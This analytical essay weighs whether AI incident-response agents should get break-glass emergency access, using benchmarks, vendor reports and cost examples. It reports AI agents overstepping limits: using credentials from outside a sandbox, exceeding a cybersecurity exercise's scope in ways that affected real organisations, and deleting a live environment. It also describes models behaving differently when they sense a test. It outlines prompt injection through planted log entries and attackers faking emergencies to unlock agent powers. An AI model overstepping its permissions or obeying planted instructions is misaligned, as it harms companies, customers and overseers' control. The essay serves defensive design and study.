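Suppose 40% of payments are failing at the imaginary online shop. The agent lengthens a time limit, and failures rise to 60%. It restores the old limit, which brings failures back to 40%, and tries another repair. If the shop loses £10,000 a minute when nobody can pay, two minutes at the higher failure rate still cost it an extra £4,000.

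On AIOpsLab and ITBench, Stratus repaired at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents. On SREGym without noise, it diagnosed fewer failures than Claude Code with the same model but repaired slightly more, which Clark and colleagues credit to its ability to undo and retry. With noise, it fell well behind Claude Code, possibly because a passing disturbance can make a good repair look harmful, so Stratus reverses it.

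The measurement in step 3 also has to show whether the system is working correctly, because a change that stops error messages by silently discarding orders would pass a check on the error rate. Restoring the recorded state could erase an engineer's work if she has changed the same settings in the meantime.

*Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that work with data. After each attempt, a check either accepts the result or makes the agent try again, up to a limit. The check combines execution errors, signs of low confidence and the model's own reflection on its work. The last two are weaker evidence than a measured fall in failed payments, because a model can be confident and wrong.

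Some actions can't be reversed at all:

- **Deleting data that has no backup.** Recreating the database restores its structure but not its contents.
- **Leaking a secret.** A company can replace a leaked password, but it can't take back customer records that someone has copied.
- **Sending a message.** A correction to customers doesn't unsend the first email, and some of them may already have acted on it.

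An agent with read-only access can still expose personal information. AWS warns that its agent doesn't filter such information out of its summaries, and the agent can post findings to Slack and ticketing systems. If a log contains customers' names, the agent may copy them to people who shouldn't see them. AWS advises companies to remove personal information before it reaches the logs.

### Repair times and errors in real companies

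Most field evidence covers finding causes rather than carrying out repairs, and it comes from companies with an interest in the result. AWS publishes an account from Western Governors University, a US online university, which used an agent to resolve one disruption in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours. Zenchef, a restaurant software company, used an agent to finish an investigation in 20 to 30 minutes and thought the work would have taken one to two hours by hand. Both longer times are estimates, and AWS chose which customers to feature.

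AWS also reported that customers in the preview cut their repair times by "up to 75%". That is the best result, not the average, so some customers may have seen no improvement. When the product became generally available, InfoQ (2026) reported that many developers on Reddit questioned who would be accountable for its actions.

*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* describes three research systems with longer records in production. KRCA reduced diagnosis time by 77.3% over six months. XiHe assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in a year but reduced the time to find a cause by only 25.8%. Differences in the incidents or starting points may explain the gap as much as the quality of the agents. According to the survey, every production report comes from the operator that built the agent, and nobody has independently repeated the results.

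The third system, DualLane, is the most relevant to emergency changes because its operator reported errors. After the system had been in use for more than a year, the operator reported a rate of 7.1% for "agent-induced errors". If that is a share of the plans the agent carried out, it is nearly five times the 1.5% of emergency changes that caused incidents at British financial firms in 2019. The comparison is rough because many errors never cause incidents.

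### What the tests leave out

The noise in SREGym is accidental and comes from real, accurately logged events that the agent misreads. In a real company, the logs themselves can be wrong, since a server's clock may be off or an old program may report success when it has failed. An attacker can also plant false evidence.

None of SREGym's faults involves an attacker, but AWS warns about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. An operations agent reads logs and resource labels, and outsiders can sometimes influence what logs contain. For example, an attacker could type a false repair instruction into the name field of a sign-in page that logs failed attempts. During an outage, the agent might then propose the attacker's change as the fix.

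AWS's security guidance from June 2026 listed the agent's inability to change resources as one protection against this. Since August, companies that turn on directed actions have relied more on the approver and the list of supported operations. The list can rule out a dangerous type of change, such as opening a firewall. If a change is on the list, the approver, who may be tired, has to notice when a plausible proposal is based on a planted log entry.

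Rare failures are also hard to test. Researchers thought of the 13 unfamiliar problems in SREGym and could reproduce them. These problems differ from an outage that disables the monitoring system and the agent's own sign-in, as Cloudflare's failure in November 2025 might have done, because such an outage may prevent the agent from running at all.

The scores also don't measure the harm done by a wrong repair. A failed run counts the same whether the agent changes nothing or destroys a database. Suppose an agent repairs 76 of 100 incidents and saves £100,000 each time, or £7.6 million in total. If one of its 24 failures destroys £10 million worth of data and the others do no harm, the company loses £2.4 million overall, but the agent's repair rate is still 76%, the same as if no data had been lost.

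## Arguments for and against giving AI agents emergency access

The case for giving AI agents break-glass access rests on five premises:

1. Waiting for a person's approval is costly.
2. The agent is competent.
3. The organisation can limit the agent's powers.
4. Engineers can reverse the agent's mistakes.
5. A later review will catch misuse.

Together, the premises imply that delay does more harm than acting without approval can be expected to do. A competent agent is less likely to cause harm, and any harm it does cause will be smaller if its actions are limited and can be undone. A careful review lets the organisation correct the agent before the next emergency. One premise can partly make up for another, so an agent that often makes mistakes might be acceptable if engineers could easily undo everything it did.

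### What companies and researchers propose

Most published designs reserve emergency access for people. AWS's break-glass procedures for agent systems cover how staff can carry on by hand when their agents fail or behave unexpectedly. AWS suggests switching to these procedures when, for example, the agents' error rate stays above 50% for 15 minutes or all the agents have been down for five minutes. It also recommends that staff keep the instructions somewhere that doesn't depend on the agents, walk through them every quarter and hold a full drill twice a year. If an agent held the same emergency access, it could damage the tools that staff need to repair its mistakes.

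*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) applies the same separation to a system for authorising agents' changes. Emergency identities belong to human operators, and agents can't use the credentials for those identities. The organisation authorises and audits each emergency use separately from the agents' work.

In *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for connecting agents to other software, an agent drafts a risky change and an administrator approves or rejects it. The emergency power in this design lets an administrator stop an agent during an incident by disabling its application, which cuts off all its requests at once.

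Some vendors use the term "break-glass" for agents. Prefactor's glossary entry *Break-Glass Access (Agent)* applies the usual definition to agents and adds an automatic time limit. Adaptive's *Autonomous Incident Response* describes "break-glass identities" for agents that work only during a declared incident and expire automatically, but an on-call reviewer must approve each elevated action before the agent carries it out. Adaptive's product is therefore closer to just-in-time access with a second person's approval, and an agent using it couldn't take elevated actions if the reviewer didn't answer.

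### Whether waiting is costly enough

At the imaginary online shop, a second engineer awake at night could cut the wait for approval from 20 minutes to two. Saving 18 minutes in a single outage would be worth £180,000, enough to justify paying her £150,000 a year.

A smaller company that loses £100 a minute would save only £1,800 per outage by having a faster approver, and would need 84 outages a year to justify paying for one. But it also loses little by waiting. A company that loses enough from delay to justify a serious risk can usually afford a faster approver.

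That argument doesn't cover two cases. Some damage, such as an intruder copying customer records, happens too fast for any approver to stop. An agent that could cut the intruder's connection within seconds might prevent most of the loss, and an engineer could restore the connection later if the alarm was false. Paying for more approvers also may not help when an outage disables the approval system or leaves everyone unreachable. The first premise is strong in these two cases and fairly weak elsewhere.

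### Whether agents are competent and stay within limits

The best agents tested in SREGym repaired about three-quarters of the failures, and newer models probably do better. A tired engineer also makes mistakes at 3 a.m., and there may be nobody awake to do the repair, so agents should be compared with what would happen without them. But agents did worst on unfamiliar failures, and an outage that takes down the approval system is likely to be unfamiliar.

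An agent also has to stay within its limits when they get in the way of its task. Anthropic has tested this on its Claude Mythos models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in the November results, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5. That is a large improvement, but 3.1% is still about one scenario in 32, and the agent at PocketOS did its damage with a credential it had come across.

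Overstepping appears to be much rarer in ordinary use. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its monitoring had found it in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from a model). In those cases the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. This eases concern about malice more than concern about emergencies, in which an agent has an urgent task and a control may be blocking it.

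Overstepping can also harm outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of a cybersecurity exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the exercise, had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally available models, so the rate doesn't apply to an operations agent with tight controls.

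Models may also behave differently in tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that, by Anthropic's own scoring, awareness of being tested shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. The 3.1% could therefore be too low or too high as a forecast for real emergencies.

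Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, requires models to fail a task rather than work around the rules. An agent that followed this requirement would stop and report when it met a locked system, even during an outage. A supporter of emergency access could correctly reply that an agent with authorised break-glass access is following the rules, but the agent would then have to treat the same bypass as forbidden on most days and permitted in an emergency. If the agent also decided what counts as an emergency, it could give itself permission, so a separate system or a person should make that decision.

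### Whether an organisation can limit the agent's powers

Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, argues that organisations should design their controls as if an attacker already had full command of the agent. Written instructions to the model may help, but they guarantee nothing. The paper gives example rules for Kubernetes, which the system's central server enforces on every request from an agent:

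- Agents may not delete running services.
- Agents may not reduce the number of copies of a service to zero.
- Agents may not change the parts of the system that control everything else.

These rules would hold even if an agent found a stolen token and sent its requests directly to the server. Podala Narasimha hasn't measured how well the whole design resists attacks, but engineers can test each rule before they rely on it.

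People use break-glass access when the normal limits prevent a repair. An emergency role that keeps all of those limits therefore adds nothing, but removing them gives the agent the kind of broad permissions that Kiro had when it deleted a live environment.

An organisation could lift only some limits during an emergency. For example, it might let an agent restore earlier settings on any service but never delete data or change permissions. This is a reasonable design, but if the organisation is satisfied that the agent can safely restore settings during an emergency, it could approve that repair in advance and wouldn't need to call it break-glass access.

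### Whether engineers can reverse the mistakes in time

An agent can undo some of its failed repairs, but it cannot undo leaking a secret or losing data that has no backup. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, which makes sense because an organisation can recover from a reversible mistake it failed to prevent.

Reversal also depends on timing. A change is reversible in practice only if

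**time during which undo remains available > time until someone notices the mistake**

Railway now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, which is long enough for a review the next afternoon. If it kept them for only one hour, a volume that an agent deleted by mistake at 02:30 could not be recovered when someone reviewed the change at 14:00.

Even a mistake that engineers can fully reverse may be expensive before they reverse it. If the agent's change stopped payments at 02:30 and the alarms reached nobody, the shop would lose £6.9 million by 14:00. Restoring the settings would not bring back those sales. Later changes can also depend on the mistaken one, so undoing it breaks something else.

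### How far an agent can get before the review

The engineer in the online shop restored one file and read another, and a colleague reviewed both actions the next day. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 8,640 actions in 24 hours. The table is based on an assumed review time of two minutes per action.

| Time before review | Actions taken | Time needed to review them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 | 12 minutes |
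| 10 minutes | 60 | 2 hours |
| 1 hour | 360 | 12 hours |
| 24 hours | 8,640 | 288 hours |

The 288 hours amount to 36 eight-hour days. If the agent's first action was wrong, it could have taken 8,639 more actions based on that mistake before the review began.

Even an agent that rarely oversteps can also be likely to do so at least once over many actions. Anthropic reported an upper limit of 0.01% of completions for overstepping. If an agent overstepped in 0.01% of its actions and took 8,640 actions a day, the chance of at least one instance in a day would be 1 − 0.9999⁸⁶⁴⁰, or about 58%. This is only a rough estimate, because the true rate may be much lower and actions may not match completions one to one.

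Most emergencies last less than a day, and many of an agent's actions only read information. If 95% of the 360 actions in an hour were reads, the reviewer could check the 18 changes in 36 minutes. She would still need to check the reads somehow, because an agent can expose private data without changing anything. Podala Narasimha also recommends automatic cut-offs and limits on how fast agents act. A cap of 20 changes per emergency would keep the review to 40 minutes, though the agent might reach the cap halfway through a repair.

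Software can help with the review too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents. In August 2026, it found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further incidents as serious as the four.

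No team of people could have read that many transcripts. But the fourth incident went undetected for about seven months because the first search missed some records, much as an auditor can't review a change that nobody listed. A model reviewing another version of itself may also share that version's blind spots. Automated review is useful for finding patterns and choosing what people should read, but it is too uncertain to be the only check on an agent with emergency powers.

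### Why the prospect of review doesn't deter software

Review discourages some people from misusing access, as the warning emails to hospital employees did, because people remember a warning and want to keep their jobs. An agent has no job to lose, and unless it has a memory of earlier sessions, it won't know in the next emergency what a reviewer concluded about the last one.

Telling an agent that someone will check its work may change what it does, since there is evidence that models respond to signs of being tested. Nobody seems to have measured whether this makes agents more careful during emergencies.

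Review of an agent works mainly by correcting it. When the reviewer finds a mistake, engineers remove a permission, rewrite an instruction or switch to a different model. In one respect this is better than disciplining a person, because one fix can apply to every copy of the agent. But every copy also has the flaw until somebody finds it. If a company runs 50 copies, the same weakness could affect 50 repairs, whereas one careless engineer's weakness would affect only that engineer's work.

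Accountability can still deter people from giving agents overly broad permissions. If managers hold an engineer responsible for what her agent does, she has a reason to choose narrow permissions before an emergency. This works only if she knows what she is granting and has a narrower option.

### False emergencies

An emergency rule gives an attacker a new target. If software gives an agent extra power whenever certain conditions hold, the attacker can try to create those conditions instead of stealing a credential.

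Suppose the shop's agent gets break-glass access when payments are failing and no approver has replied for ten minutes. An attacker could cause a small payment fault or fake one in the monitoring data. The attacker could also choose a time when the approvers are likely to be asleep, or flood them with messages so that they miss the request. The agent would then get emergency access under the rule, with a valid incident number and an accurate log.

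The attacker also has to influence what the agent does next, perhaps by planting instructions in a log. A person can be deceived too, but she is less likely to mistake a line in a log for an order from her employer, and she can call a colleague if something seems odd.

Podala Narasimha cites the idea that serious harm typically requires one session to combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to send information out or change something. The programmer Willison popularised this idea, and Meta turned it into a rule for agents. An incident-response agent with break-glass access would have all three elements. It can hardly avoid reading logs, which may contain untrusted input, so the organisation has to restrict what else the agent can do.

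Several precautions would make a false emergency harder to create or less useful:

- **Independent evidence.** A separate program tries to buy something from the shop every minute. The emergency opens only if these purchases fail as well as the normal payment figures.
- **A separate decision.** The agent can report a fault but can't declare an emergency or raise its severity.
- **No reward for silence.** An approver's failure to reply opens only a few safe repairs.
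- **A way to stop.** Anyone on call can cut off the agent without the approval system.

Independent evidence doesn't help when the attacker has caused a real fault. The best protection then is to give the emergency role few permissions that an attacker would want. Even a simple rollback could help an attacker by bringing back a security flaw that the newer version had fixed. The company should therefore exclude versions with known security flaws from the list that an agent may restore.

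### Ordinary automation already acts alone

Supporters of emergency access can point out that companies already let software change production without human approval. Google prefers automation to any other way of making changes, and Cloudflare's Snapstone reverses a bad configuration automatically. If a conventional program may restore an earlier version without approval, it seems arbitrary to forbid an AI agent to do the same.

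Podala Narasimha answers that people can review a conventional program's code and see what it will do. An agent's behaviour depends on the model, its instructions and everything it reads during the task. Engineers know what an automatic rollback will do when they approve it, but they don't know which actions they are approving when they give an agent broad access.

Predictability depends on the range of actions software can take as well as on whether it uses AI, so the difference between AI agents and conventional code is smaller than it may seem. An agent that can run only one command is quite predictable, while large conventional programs can interact in ways that no reviewer foresees. Conventional code also fails, as it did in Cloudflare's February 2026 outage.

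The comparison with automation therefore supports letting agents make narrow repairs, but not giving them break-glass access. An automatic rollback program normally has permission to do one job, and nobody gives it an emergency account for faults it wasn't built to handle. Even Microsoft's agent in Autonomous mode has only the permissions people have given it.

### Three middle options

A company that rejects full break-glass access for its agent can still let it help in an emergency.

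A company can restrict the agent to a small set of repairs that engineers have approved in advance, such as restoring the last working settings. The agent can still choose the wrong repair or repeat a useless restart, so the company should limit how often each one can run. Review afterward is quick because the log contains only a few familiar actions. However, the set won't cover a failure that nobody foresaw.

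**The agent requests access and a person grants it.** *Beyond Zero* (2026) describes a version that requires two confirmations for access to data. The person the agent works for must first confirm that she intended the access, which can stop an agent that has strayed from its task. The team that owns the data must then approve the access, in case the person herself shouldn't have the data.

Requiring human approval for an agent's actions is only as effective as the people who review the requests. Budichenko, in *AI Agents for Incident Response*, a talk for operations engineers, warns that people rubber-stamp AI suggestions and even says that keeping a human in the loop "doesn't work". Budichenko still recommends checking high-risk actions and anything an agent would carry out by itself. An approver is more likely to notice a mistake if she sees the exact command and its likely effect, and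 if she gets few requests.

If nobody answers an approval request, the system needs a default. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) presents a design for controlling companies' agents in which a request that times out either ends or stays on hold, and is never approved by default. This protects against an attacker who keeps approvers away, but it also lets a real outage continue.

One safeguard is to limit agents' emergency access to reversible actions. Podala Narasimha advises routing changes through a system that keeps a history and allows rollback, and the UPA design lets agents perform operations alone if they are both low-risk and reversible. Restarting an industrial process may be reversible, since an operator can stop it again, but the design lists restarting a safety-critical process among the actions that need a person. The company has to classify actions in advance, because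 an agent that classifies its own could misclassify one during an emergency.

### An outage in which nobody answers

Suppose that at 03:00 a faulty change stops payments at the online shop, and a network failure takes down the approval service at the same time. The on-call engineer doesn't answer, and the next person arrives at 07:00. At £10,000 a minute, four hours of failed payments would cost £2.4 million.

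| Option | What the agent can do | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-approved repairs | Restore the last working settings | Payments return if the settings caused the fault; otherwise the agent stops and keeps calling for help |
| Request and grant | Prepare a repair and wait | Payments stay down until someone answers, but the repair is ready |
| Reversible actions only | Try several repairs and undo those that fail | A better chance of recovery, with a risk of making the outage worse for a while |
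| Full break-glass access | Anything the emergency role allows | The best chance against an unforeseen fault, and the greatest possible damage |

None of the options that let the agent act would work if the agent needed the failed network to sign in or reach the payment service. Before an outage, the shop would have to give the agent a local way to make repairs and test that method with the normal systems switched off.

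Full access looks most attractive in this outage because nobody else is available to act. Whether it is worth the risk depends on how many more outages it would end than a narrow set of pre-approved repairs. Suppose the pre-approved repairs would end 60% of such outages at once, and full access would end 80%. The extra 20 percentage points are worth £480,000 per outage. If a serious mistake with full access would destroy £30 million worth of data, full access is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of such a mistake by less than 1.6 percentage points. These figures are invented, and nobody has published real ones. Unless the shop has good evidence that the added risk is below that threshold, it would do better to start with pre-approved repairs and add others as it learns which ones it needs.

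The shop could also make it more likely that someone answers. AWS warns against manual procedures that only one or two people can carry out. If the shop trained a third person, gave her a phone on a different network and put an emergency key in a safe near her home, she might begin the repair at 03:30. Starting then would save up to £2.1 million in this outage, and she could do the repair even if the fault had also disabled the agent.
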